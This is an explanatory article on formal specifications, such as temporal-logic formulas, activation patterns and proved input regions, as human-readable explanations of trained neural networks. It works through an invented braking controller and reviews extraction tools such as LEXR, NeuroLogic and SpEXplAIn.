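# Formal specifications as explanations of neural network behaviour: what breaking them into components does for human understanding

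## What formal specifications are and when one explains a network

A formal specification is a statement of what a system does, or must do, written in a language with exact rules for when the statement is true. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice of checking code against such statements to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, who proved that a small routine always finishes and produces the factorial of its input. Turing broke the routine into single instructions, proved a short result about each one, and combined the results into a proof about the whole routine.

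Researchers have since also proposed formal specifications as readable explanations of trained neural networks and other learned controllers. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) suggest in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* that this proposal rests on two properties that deep networks lack. Most or all numbers in a specification have a meaning, and the specification often fits into a few paragraphs. Claims that specifications are readable are common, but they found that these claims are rarely tested. A specification that covers much of a network's behaviour also tends to be long, so the proposal depends on decomposition, which means splitting a specification into smaller parts that a person or a machine can handle separately.

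### The network as a function

A trained neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing the values through a graph of simple operations. In Albarghouthi's smallest example, one node computes 2x + 1 and another replaces negative values with zero, so the whole network computes max(0, 2x + 1), which anyone can read. Practical networks chain together far more operations. The constants in those operations, called weights, are adjusted automatically to fit data and have no stated meaning.

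The example from here on is an invented braking controller. This network, f, takes two inputs, the distance d in metres to an obstacle ahead and the closing speed v in metres per second, and outputs a brake command b between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). Its file contains rows of weights, none of them labelled with a concept such as stopping distance.

The simplest formal specification of such a network has an input-output form: for all x, if Pre(x) then Post(f(x)). The precondition Pre picks out a set of inputs, and the postcondition Post restricts the outputs. For the braking controller, one might write that for all d and v, if d < 10 and v > 5, then f(d, v) ≥ 0.5. The three comparisons here are atomic predicates, the smallest true-or-false statements in a specification. They are easy to write because the inputs are physical quantities. Predicates over camera pixels are harder to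 write, and *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using additional trained networks in their place.

Engineers have used the same form for aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the oldest benchmark in the field, a collision-avoidance network that turns five measurements into one of five steering advisories. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One requires the network not to advise "clear of conflict" if an intruding aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

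Verification checks, usually by machine, whether a system meets its specification. For the input-output form, a verifier tries to find a counterexample, an input that makes Pre true and Post false, or to prove that none exists. Validation is the separate judgement, by people, of whether the specification captures what they want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, call validation inherently human-centred and point out that research has given it much less attention than verification. A network can pass verification even when its specification fails validation, because a verifier takes the specification as given.

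### Always, eventually and until

The input-output form covers one input at a time, but a requirement such as "brake within a second of getting too close" concerns a stretch of time. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". A formula in temporal logic is true or false of a trace, which is one recorded run of the system. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a trace as a sequence of steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) treats it as a set of real-valued signals and attaches a time interval to each time operator.

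| Operator | LTL, at step n | STL, at time t, with interval from a to b |
|---|---|---|
| Always (G x) | x is true at step n and at every later step | x is true at every moment from t + a to t + b |
| Eventually (F x) | x is true at step n or at some later step | x is true at some moment from t + a to t + b |
| Until (x U y) | y is true at step n or some later step m, and x is true at every step from n up to, but not including, m | y is true at some moment t′ from t + a to t + b, and x is true at every moment from t up to, but not including, t′ |

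LTL also has a "next" operator, X, which refers to the step after the present one. *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) states the convention that an STL operator with no interval applies to the whole signal.

The STL column follows the rules in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2026). *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) defines "until" more strictly, requiring x to still be true at the moment y becomes true. Under the table's rule, a car that brakes to a halt satisfies the formula (v > 0) U (v ≤ 0), "the car keeps closing in until it no longer does". Under the stricter rule no car could satisfy it, because v would have to be above zero and not above zero at the same instant. Both rules are exact,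 but the usual English gloss, which *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) gives as "y eventually holds and x holds until that point", fits either one, so a reader has to know which rule is being used.

### A worked trace

Suppose that the makers of the braking controller adopt this STL formula, in which the small figures give each interval in seconds:

**G₀₋₄(d ≥ 5) ∧ G₀₋₃((d < 25 ∧ v > 5) → F₀₋₁(b ≥ 0.5))**

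The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". The distance must stay at or above 5 metres for four seconds. If, at any moment in the first three seconds, the obstacle is nearer than 25 metres and the car is closing faster than 5 metres per second, the brake command must also reach at least 0.5 within one second. The first clause has the same form as a requirement in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018), where a car with automatic emergency braking must always stay at least 2 units from the obstacle.

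The trace below has one sample per second. STL is defined over continuous time, but Kenwright and colleagues use a sampled version and note that the two agree under certain conditions. The upper rows hold the data, and each lower row follows from rows above it.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 30 | 22 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Closing speed v (m/s) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
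| Brake command b | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| d ≥ 5 | true | true | true | true | true |
| d < 25 | false | true | true | true | true |
| v > 5 | true | true | true | false | false |
| b ≥ 0.5 | false | false | true | true | false |
| d < 25 ∧ v > 5 | false | true | true | false | false |
| F₀₋₁(b ≥ 0.5) | false | true | true | true | not needed |
| If the row "d < 25 ∧ v > 5" is true, so is the row below it | true | true | true | true | not needed |

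The first clause, "always d ≥ 5", is true because d is at least 5 at all five samples in the distance row. In the second clause, the condition for braking is false at second 0, and an "if … then" with a false condition counts as true whatever follows. At second 1 the car is 22 metres away and closing at 8 metres per second, so the condition is true. The brake command is still 0 then, but "eventually within one second" also includes second 2, where the command is 0.8. The last row is therefore true from second 0 to second 3, which makes the second clause and the whole formula true.

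Without the "eventually" operator, the brake command would have to reach 0.5 at once. The last row would then be false at second 1, and the formula would fail. A reader could trace the failure back up the table to a single cell.

### Four things called decomposition

The table shows decomposition in the logician's sense. The truth of a formula follows from the truth of its sub-formulas and the way the operators join them, which makes the language compositional. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) states the same principle for meaning in general and follows custom in attributing it to the logician Gottlob Frege. Every formula of LTL or STL has this property, including those that run over several lines and are hard to read. The property guarantees that a patient reader can work out whether a formula is true, but it doesn't determine how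 many readers would get it right.

The two clauses of the braking formula are also independent requirements. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023) states that a network satisfies a set of specifications exactly when it satisfies each one. An engineer can therefore give the distance clause to one colleague and the braking clause to another. This works only where "and" joins the parts at the outermost level. F₀₋₁(b ≥ 0.5) is a sub-formula of the second clause but not a requirement, because the car should not have to brake every second regardless of the road.

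Specifications can also have named intermediate concepts, which are definitions that other parts of the specification refer to by name. For example, a car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs v²/8 metres to bring a closing speed of v down to zero. If the gap is d metres, spare(d, v) = d − v²/8 is the distance that would be left after such a stop, and the rest of the specification can use "spare < 10" in place of the arithmetic. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) includes a closely related condition in its specification for a neural cruise controller, requiring that enough distance remains to avoid a collision by emergency braking.

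Replacing a name with its definition never changes whether a specification is true, but it can make the specification much longer. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of robustness, the property that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. For an image classifier, this property takes one line in mathematical notation but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard format for network verifiers, which has no way to define and reuse terms. Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, support named definitions.

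In the remaining sense of the word, a component specification describes one part of the network itself, such as a layer or a group of layers. For the braking controller, one might state that the early layers compute v²/8, and another that the later layers subtract this value from d and compare the result with a threshold. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) formalise accounts of this sort in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. The analyst cuts the network into successive stages, writes a readable program for each stage, and tests each program against the stage it describes. Even if each program is nearly right, the chain of programs may be wrong, because small errors can compound from one stage to the next. The whole therefore does not follow from the parts as it does for sub-formulas.

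Evidence about one of these operations does not carry over to the others. An experiment showing that people understand a rule set better with named concepts would give no reason to think that a network's layers have clean descriptions. A proof that every requirement in a list holds does not show whether people can understand the list. Temporal logic is compositional by definition, so this is not evidence that readers understand its formulas.

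### Prescribing and describing, in part or in full

Most of the specifications so far prescribe: they set out what the controller must do, and someone could have written them before the network existed. A specification can also describe what an existing network does. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracts statements of this second sort from trained networks, in the form of conditions on the input that guarantee a certain output. Suppose that a similar analysis of the braking controller yielded the following:

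**For all d and v, f(d, v) ≥ 0.5 exactly when v > 0 and spare(d, v) < 10.**

The trace agrees with the description. The spare distance at the five samples is 22, 14, 6, 6 and 6 metres. The brake comes on at second 2, when the spare distance has dropped below 10, and goes off at second 4, when the car has stopped closing the gap. We can also use the description to prove the earlier input-output specification by hand. Since spare(d, v) never exceeds d, whenever d < 10 and v > 5, the spare distance is below 10 and the network brakes.

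The STL formula does worse. Dreossi and colleagues define a system as satisfying a formula only if every one of its traces does, so one satisfying trace is not enough. Suppose the car starts 24 metres from the obstacle at a closing speed of 6 metres per second. The condition for braking is true immediately, but the spare distance is 19.5 metres and is still 13.5 metres a second later, so the network does not brake in time and the second clause is false. The car nevertheless brakes soon afterwards and stops more than 7 metres short of the obstacle. Verification fails, but it may well be the formula that needs fixing.

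A mismatch between a network and a prescription means that either the network or the prescription is at fault, whereas a mismatch with a description means that the description is wrong. Faithfulness is how closely a specification matches what the network computes. Gauderis and colleagues separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. The rule about spare distance could be behaviourally faithful both to a network that computes v²/8 in its early layers and to one that has in effect memorised a table of distances and speeds, and telling them apart would require component specifications.

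Specifications also differ in how much they cover. The rule about spare distance is complete about whether the command reaches 0.5 but partial about its exact value, which could be 0.6 or 0.8. People cannot completely specify what a network should do for most of the tasks they give it. Albarghouthi contrasts Turing's factorial routine, which must match a mathematical definition, with recognizing cats in images, which has no such definition. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) therefore recommends partial specifications, which give necessary conditions for correctness. A complete description of what a network does always exists, because the network with all its weights is one, but *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* treats that description as uninteresting.

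### True specifications that explain little

A list of a network's weights describes it exactly but doesn't help anyone understand it. At the other extreme, the specification "the brake command lies between 0 and 1" is short and true, but it is compatible with any controller, including one that never brakes. Gauderis and colleagues similarly argue that describing a component of a network as "a mathematical function" is valid but trivial. They therefore require an interpretation to contain enough detail to reconstruct what each component computes, within a chosen error, and prefer the shortest interpretation that meets this requirement.

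A specification can also be true only because its condition never arises. The braking clause, for example, is true the whole time the road is empty.

Other failures depend on what the reader wanted to know. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, use "specification" for the kind of explanation a user asks for. They draw on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account of explanations as answers to contrastive questions, which ask why one outcome occurred and not one of the alternatives. At second 1 of the trace, for example, a reader might ask why the controller waited at 22 metres when it could have braked. The STL formula is true of this trace but doesn't explain the choice, because it permits either braking at that moment or waiting, as long as the command arrives within a second. The rule about spare distance is also true of the trace, and it does explain the choice,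 because the controller had 14 metres to spare and the threshold is 10. It doesn't explain why training produced that threshold.

### Three tests of understanding

Whether a person has understood a specification depends on what they can do with it. Three tasks recur in research on the subject, all of which get harder as the number of cases to consider grows.

The easiest task is to predict one output. Given the rule about spare distance and an input of 16 metres at 8 metres per second, a reader subtracts 8 from 16, sees that the result is below 10, and predicts braking. Simulatability is the ability to predict the system's output from the explanation and an input. It requires a specification that determines the output. A reader who has only the STL formula cannot make the prediction, however well they understand the formula, because it allows the command to come now or a moment later.

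Judging whether one trace fits a formula takes more steps. Greenman and colleagues call this "trace satisfaction" and tested students and researchers on it, using LTL formulas about coloured lights and a toy locomotive rather than neural networks. Nested operators make the task harder because their time windows add up. Kenwright and colleagues run the formula "always, from tick 2 to tick 6, eventually, within 1 to 4 ticks, the gap is safe" on a simulated cruise controller, where a tick is one sampling step. The result can depend on the gap as late as tick 10, and their monitor cannot give a verdict until tick 7. They built an interactive display because they consider nested operators unintuitive. Machines do this task reliably, so testing people on it is mainly useful as a diagnostic, because someone who misjudges a single trace has probably misread an operator.

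The hardest task is validation, which means judging whether every behaviour that the specification permits is acceptable. A table of truth values can't settle this, because the reader has to come up with the traces as well as judge them. For example, a car might start 26 metres from the obstacle, close at exactly 5 metres per second, and never brake. Its distance after four seconds is 6 metres, which satisfies the first clause of the braking formula, and its speed is never above 5, which satisfies the second. It hits the obstacle after 5.2 seconds. Each clause looks sensible alone, and only a reader who considers them together and looks for failures will notice the gap. The controller with the spare-distance rule would have braked in time, but the formula does not require it to.

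Siu and colleagues set people this task using STL constraints on a robot's movements in capture the flag. They counted a specification as valid only if every plan that satisfied it won the game. Hurley and colleagues, using a similar grid game, had some participants support their answers with examples. Before calling a specification invalid, a participant had to produce one path that satisfied it and lost, which is enough to prove it invalid. Before calling it valid, they had to produce only three paths that satisfied it and won, even though other paths that satisfied it might lose.

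## Extracting specifications from a trained network's behaviour

The braking example came with its rule about spare distance, but for a real network someone has to find such a rule. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) points out that writing one rule for each input pattern that activates a neuron turns the network into a large lookup table. The paper revives a more compact form from the field's early days, the M-of-N rule, which is true when at least M of N conditions hold. "At least 3 of these 5" replaces ten separate rules, one for each choice of three conditions.

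Compact notation can shorten a specification only to a limited extent. Most methods also shorten it by allowing a small error rate or by describing the network on only part of its input space.

### LEXR: proposing a formula and testing it

*A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (Ghosh and Neider, 2020) introduces LEXR, a method for explaining recurrent neural networks in linear temporal logic (LTL). A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. LEXR handles networks that accept or reject a sequence after reading it. It treats them as black boxes, so it only needs to run them on sequences it chooses.

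The user starts with a query, an LTL formula that picks out the sequences of interest. The goal is to find a formula that is true of exactly the sequences that satisfy the query and that the network accepts. In Ghosh and Neider's example, the network accepts sequences made up entirely of a's or entirely of b's. For the query F a, "the sequence contains an a", the answer should be G a, "every symbol is an a".

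Two programs, a learner and a verifier, then take turns. The learner keeps a list of sequences with the correct verdict on each, and proposes the smallest formula that gives the correct verdict on all of them. To find it, the learner translates the question "does any formula of size n or less fit the list?" into propositional logic and runs a standard solver on it for different values of n. A formula's size is its number of distinct sub-formulas, so (F a) ∧ (F b) has size 5: a, b, F a, F b and the whole formula. The verifier draws random sequences and compares the formula's verdict on each with the correct one, which it gets by running the network and checking the query. Any sequence on which the verdicts differ goes on the learner's list, and the learner proposes again. If the verdicts agree on every sequence drawn, LEXR returns the formula.

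Suppose the network accepts any sequence of a's, b's and c's that contains an a, and the query is "the sequence contains a b". An invented run might begin like this:

| Proposed formula | Meaning | Counterexample | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | no sequence qualifies | ab | true |
| a | the first symbol is an a | ac | false |
| F b | there is a b somewhere | cb | false |
| a U b | a's continue until a b comes | acb | true |
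| a ∧ F b | the first symbol is an a, and there is a b somewhere | ba | true |

Each proposal is the smallest formula, or one of the smallest, that fits the counterexamples above it. On this problem, the real LEXR found the correct formula, (F a) ∧ (F b). It took 13.5 seconds on average and drew about 1,400 random sequences.

The guarantee depends on how many sequences the verifier draws. The user sets a tolerated error ε and a tolerated risk δ, and in round i the verifier draws (1/ε)(i ln 2 − ln δ) sequences, rounded up. The experiments set both to 0.05, which gives 74 sequences in the first round and about 14 more in each round than in the one before. A formula that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of all sequences passes n random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the verifier draws enough sequences to keep this below δ/2ⁱ. Summed over all rounds, the risk of returning such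 a formula is at most δ. So when LEXR stops on its own with both settings at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that its formula is wrong on fewer than 5% of sequences. Computer scientists call such a result "probably approximately correct".

The 5% error limit in Ghosh and Neider's method applies to all sequences that the verifier might draw, including those outside the query. If fewer than 5% of them satisfy the query, the formula "false" meets the guarantee no matter what the network does on those that do. Several of their sanity checks, such as asking which sequences made up only of left parentheses the network accepts, correctly return "false". But for a rare enough kind of sequence, the same answer would give no information about what the network accepts.

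In the hardest reported test, the network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses. LEXR's formulas were 100% accurate for nine of twelve queries, and none was larger than size 8. For the other three queries, LEXR reached its 400-second time limit and returned formulas with an average accuracy of 54%. Ghosh and Neider compared LEXR with an earlier method that extracts finite automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions. The automata had 44 or more states on average and were more accurate than LEXR's formulas for three of the queries.

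The formulas also exposed faults that ordinary testing had missed. A network trained to recognise email addresses scored 99.97% on about 3,800 test strings. Valid addresses in this exercise could not begin with a digit, so the query "the string begins with a digit" should have returned "false". LEXR returned a different formula because the verifier had found several strings beginning with a digit that the network accepted.

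Ghosh and Neider use a formula's size to measure how easy it is to understand, and they did not ask anyone to read the output. One of their results gives reason to doubt this measure. They trained a network on G(a → X b), "every a is immediately followed by a b", a rule of size 5. LEXR returned G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)), a formula of size 7. The second formula is only slightly larger, but it puts one "until" inside another, and most people would need pencil and paper to work out what it permits.

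Later work on learning temporal formulas has mostly started from recorded data rather than a trained network. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) reports scaling problems in the solver-based approach that LEXR's learner adapts, and trains a special network from which a formula can be read. Fronda and Abbas (2022), in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, do something similar for STL and find that different formulas can fit the same data about equally well. The data alone may therefore not determine which formula a reader sees. LEXR breaks such ties by size, which is sensible only to the extent that smaller formulas are easier to read.

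### Patterns of active neurons

Other methods use the activity of neurons inside the network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) considers networks whose neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so each neuron is either active or inactive on any given input. An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. The specification has the input-output form, with the pattern as its precondition: if an input produces this pattern, the network assigns it to this class.

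To find a pattern for the handwritten digit 1, Geng and colleagues run every training image of a 1 through the network and count how often each neuron is active. With a threshold δ of 0.99, a neuron that is active for at least 99% of the images goes on the active list, and one that is active for at most 1% goes on the inactive list. Lowering δ lets more neurons in, which makes the pattern longer and harder to match. They measured the effect on the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

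| Threshold δ | 1s that match their pattern (of 1,135) | Other digits that match it | 0s that match their pattern (of 980) | Other digits that match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 | 967 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 | 775 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 | 376 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 | 111 | 0 |

Counting test images can't prove how the network labels other images, so Geng and colleagues passed the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 to Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. Marabou proved that the network labels every possible input with this pattern as a 1. The proof covers 84% of the test images of 1s. By comparison, the usual robustness specifications for all the training images together covered none of the test images.

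Geng and colleagues describe the pattern as a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1, but a person could hardly check it. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) count 745 neurons in the pattern for this digit, in a network with four layers of 256 neurons. They therefore look for minimal patterns, in which dropping any requirement would make the proof fail.

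Their simplest algorithm, Coarsen, goes through the neurons one by one. It drops the requirement on a neuron, runs the verifier again, and restores the requirement if the proof fails. A faster version, StochCoarsen, drops random groups of neurons at once. The third algorithm, OptAdvPrune, starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. It keeps the neurons whose state in some adversarial example differs from the pattern, because these are the ones that can shut such inputs out, and it calls the verifier only at the end. For the digit 1 the results were as follows:

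| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

The starting figure of 70% is lower than the 84% in the 2022 paper, but the trend is clear. A pattern joins its requirements with "and", so removing one makes the specification both shorter and broader.

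A minimal pattern is not a definitive list of the neurons responsible for a decision, because a network can have several minimal patterns for the same class, and the one Coarsen finds depends on the order in which it tries the neurons. Coarsen also keeps a neuron whenever the verifier fails to finish within five minutes, so some neurons may be in the pattern only because of the time limit. For VGG-19, a larger image classifier, verification was not feasible, so the patterns are unproven.

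Even the shortest pattern for the digit 1 is a list of 491 statements such as "neuron 37 in layer 2 is active". Geng and colleagues expect minimal patterns to be easier to translate into something readable, but they leave this to future work. Their experiments measure coverage and how much computation is needed, and don't involve people reading the patterns.

### NeuroLogic: from patterns to rules

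Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, carry out that translation without the proof. Their method works on one layer at a time. For each neuron and each class, it looks for the activation threshold that best separates the class from all other inputs. A threshold's purity score is the share of the class at or above it plus the share of all other inputs below it, so a perfect separator scores 2. The best-scoring neurons for each class become atomic predicates of the form "this neuron is at or above its threshold".

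Each of these predicates is then true or false for every training example of the class. Geng and colleagues give a small case with four predicates and five examples, which yield only three distinct rows of truth values. Each of these rows becomes a clause, such as p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₃ ∧ ¬p₄, and joining the clauses with "or" gives a rule for the class. This first rule is close to the lookup table that the method is supposed to avoid, so a decision-tree learner reduces it to a shorter one. The last step links each predicate to features of the input. Researchers who label single neurons with logical formulas also face this problem.

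Geng and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with earlier rule extractors on four small benchmarks, measuring fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network agree. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, NeuroLogic used 6 clauses for a fidelity of 90.8%, while CGXplain, an extractor from 2023, used an average of 7.4 for 91.5%. NeuroLogic did worse on an artificial problem based on "exclusive or", where it used 10.8 clauses for 90.3% and CGXplain used 3.6 for 92.4%.

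The more ambitious test used DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, in a version that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules from the first of its six layers were right about 39% of the time, and rules from the last layer were right 80.58% of the time, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. This similar accuracy does not prove that the last-layer rules reproduce the model's predictions. Each is wrong on about a fifth of the tweets, and if those errors fall on different tweets, the two could disagree on nearly 40% of the total.

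The last-layer rules have 114 clauses across the four emotions. A typical clause has four to six predicates, and the whole set has about 540. Each predicate refers to a neuron in the last layer. The rules describe the final step of the computation faithfully, but they do not describe how the five layers below produce the neurons' values.

To make the rules readable, Geng and colleagues masked words in the tweets and noted which ones switched a clause off. For sadness, the top rule in the first two layers depended mostly on words like "the" and "of", and the top rule in the last two mainly on words like "sad", "lost" and "depression". The word version is much easier to understand, but the 80.58% accuracy is for the rules about neurons. On sadness, the words had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard emotion dictionary. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and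 false alarms.

The evaluation on the small benchmarks treats having few, short clauses as evidence of readability, but none of its five measures (accuracy, fidelity, running time, number of clauses and clause length) involves a reader.

### SpEXplAIn: proved regions of the input space

NeuroLogic's rules can fail on untested inputs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) presents SpEXplAIn, a tool that produces statements about the input features themselves and proves each one. A space explanation of a class is a formula φ such that the network assigns every input satisfying φ to that class. φ is a sufficient condition, so inputs that don't satisfy it may also belong to the class.

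The method starts from one example, such as a patient whom the network classifies as at high risk of a heart attack, and constructs two formulas. Formula A fixes every feature at this patient's value. Formula B encodes the whole network and the permitted range of each feature, and requires that the output is not "high risk". The two contradict each other because the network labels this patient "high risk". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula involving arithmetic has a solution, proves the contradiction.

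The tool then extracts a Craig interpolant from the proof. This is a formula I with three properties: A implies I, I contradicts B, and I uses only variables that occur in both A and B, which here are the input features. The first property means that the patient is in the region I describes, and the second means that nobody in that region can get a different label. The interpolant keeps what the proof used and can drop other details of the patient. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) had already adapted Craig's idea to neural networks, but in a statistical form and usually in terms of a hidden layer.

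For the braking controller, take the moment when the obstacle is 14 metres away and the car is closing at 8 metres per second. A valid space explanation of "brake" would be:

**v > 0 ∧ d < 2v + 2**

The example satisfies the formula d < 2v + 2, since 14 is less than 18. The controller also brakes at every other point that satisfies the formula, because it brakes whenever d is below v²/8 + 10, and 2v + 2 is never more than that. The formula misses some cases where the controller brakes, such as 11 metres and 4 metres per second, where 11 is not less than 10. Older methods that give each feature its own interval could only produce something like "d is below 18 and v is at least 8", which cannot express that a faster car needs more room.

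Labbaf and colleagues tested several interpolation algorithms on a small heart-attack network with 13 input features. One always returned only the original patient. Three others produced explanations with an average of 51 inequalities in 0.04 seconds, while the one that aimed for the widest regions used 198 inequalities. On a network that recognizes handwritten digits, this algorithm produced more than 67,000 inequalities per image.

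Labbaf and colleagues found the raw explanations "too complicated to read", so they search for inequalities that the proof doesn't need. For the heart-attack network, an exhaustive search cut one set of explanations from 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average, but raised the time from 0.04 to about 17 seconds. The exhaustive search ran out of time on both larger networks.

Labbaf and colleagues also offer a narrower kind of explanation, which varies two chosen features and holds all the others at the patient's values. After the exhaustive search, these explanations average 9.4 inequalities, and a reader can plot them. One such plot shows high risk for greater age combined with lower blood pressure. They cite this as a relation that intuitively resembles the real world. A doctor might question it, but the study did not show the explanations to doctors or anyone else.

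*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues this line of work by using neuron activations to guide the computation. Its guided methods are significantly faster than the direct one, including a version that still encodes the entire network. Some methods still time out at certain network sizes in the more demanding experiments.

### Fanoos: letting the user set the level of detail

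All these tools return a single answer, whose length the algorithm determines. *Fanoos* (2020) presents an interactive system that combines verification techniques with machine learning and lets the user move between coarser and finer explanations. To explain when the braking controller brakes, a system of this kind might first return "when the spare distance is small". The user could then ask for more detail and get a list of ranges, such as "when d is between 10 and 12 and v is between 6 and 7".

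The coarse answer is possible only if someone has already defined "spare distance" and "small". The Fanoos paper lists generating further predicates from data as one of its next steps. It concludes from its experiments that the system can produce and navigate explanations at several levels of granularity and strength. Those results concern the range of answers available, not whether people choose a level that suits their question.

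### What extra length buys

One would expect a longer specification to cover more of a network's behaviour or to match it more closely. The published comparisons bear this out only some of the time:

| Comparison | Shorter output | Longer output |
|---|---|---|
| LEXR and automata, on a network that looks for "ab", restricted to sequences containing c | formula of size 6.9, 56.9% accurate | automaton with 43.7 states, 99.0% accurate |
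| Interval explanations and interpolants, heart-attack network | 9.3 terms, 79% of features free to vary | 51 terms, 100% of features free to vary |
| Minimal and original patterns, breast-cancer network, label 0 | 31 neurons, 95.4% of test cases covered | 102 neurons, 81.4% of test cases covered |
| NeuroLogic and ECLAIRE (an earlier extractor), gamma-ray data | 6 clauses, 90.8% fidelity | 392 clauses, 87.4% fidelity |

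LEXR's formula for "ab" is too short to be right. The correct formula, F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), has size 8, and Ghosh and Neider suspect that LEXR would have found it with more time. Interpolants are longer than intervals partly because they express relations between features, which intervals cannot do. In the other two comparisons, the extra length adds nothing useful. The original patterns include neurons that the proof doesn't need. ECLAIRE extracts rules layer by layer and substitutes them into one another, which produces hundreds of clauses that are no more faithful than NeuroLogic's six.

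Removing redundant parts from a specification takes computing time but doesn't make it less faithful. Coarsen needs hundreds of calls to the verifier, while the original pattern needed one, and the exhaustive search in SpEXplAIn takes about 400 times as long as the interpolation whose output it simplifies. Once the redundant parts are gone, a specification can become shorter only by being wrong more often or by covering less.

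Most of the readable results cover only part of the input space. This is a form of decomposition, because the user splits the space and requests an explanation of one piece. LEXR does this with queries and SpEXplAIn with pairs of features. However, the short explanations tend to cover pieces where the network's task is simple. When Ghosh and Neider queried LEXR about the parentheses network's behaviour on sequences in which a right parenthesis eventually follows every left one, it timed out and returned a formula of size 8 with no guarantee. They then queried it about sequences in which no right parenthesis ever follows a left one. This time LEXR returned an explanation with its guarantee: the network accepts such a sequence only if it contains no parentheses. That explanation is short, correct and easy to read, but it doesn't cover any sequence in which the network has to match parentheses.

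## Connecting the terms of a specification to human concepts

A formula is only as readable as its atomic predicates, so a reader who understands "and", "until" and "if … then" will still learn little from a formula about neurons 37 and 112. Suppose the braking controller receives camera images instead of a distance and a speed, and its makers want it to satisfy "if there is a stop sign, brake". Any driver understands this sentence, but the network's inputs are pixel values, so someone has to define which arrangements of pixel values count as a stop sign.

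Splitting the predicate into smaller ones doesn't solve the problem. "Stop sign" could become "red, octagonal and marked STOP", but signs fade and tilt, and branches hide them, so "red" and "octagonal" are no easier to define over pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* points out that anyone who could write such a definition could program the detector directly, without machine learning. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to supply the missing predicate, and each relies on something the verifier does not check.

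### A second network as the definition

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* introduces the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL), in which a trained network can serve as a predicate. The engineers train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs and answer "yes" or "no". The requirement on the controller f then becomes:

**For every image x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.**

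The paper calls g a specification network. A verifier treats g as more arithmetic, so an existing tool needs little modification to handle both networks at once. If the verifier succeeds, it has proved that f decelerates on every possible image for which g outputs "yes". The engineers have to trust that g outputs "yes" when there is a stop sign. The proof does not cover signs that g misses, and a false alarm can produce a counterexample even when the controller is behaving correctly.

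One of the paper's experiments shows how this trust can fail. The networks classified German traffic signs in images of 16 by 16 pixels, and the specification networks had three hidden layers of five neurons each. The property was that if g detects a certain sign, f outputs that sign. The verifier proved it for every network tested. According to the paper, the images were probably too coarse for g to detect the signs at all, in which case the property was true only because its condition was never met. On handwritten digits, the same property failed in every case that the verifier finished. A reader could not tell from the formula alone whether a proof was meaningful or empty.

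The paper recommends training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share systematic errors. It also suggests that regulators could supply reference networks. These measures would make g more trustworthy but no more readable, because the definition of "stop sign" would still be a second set of unlabelled weights.

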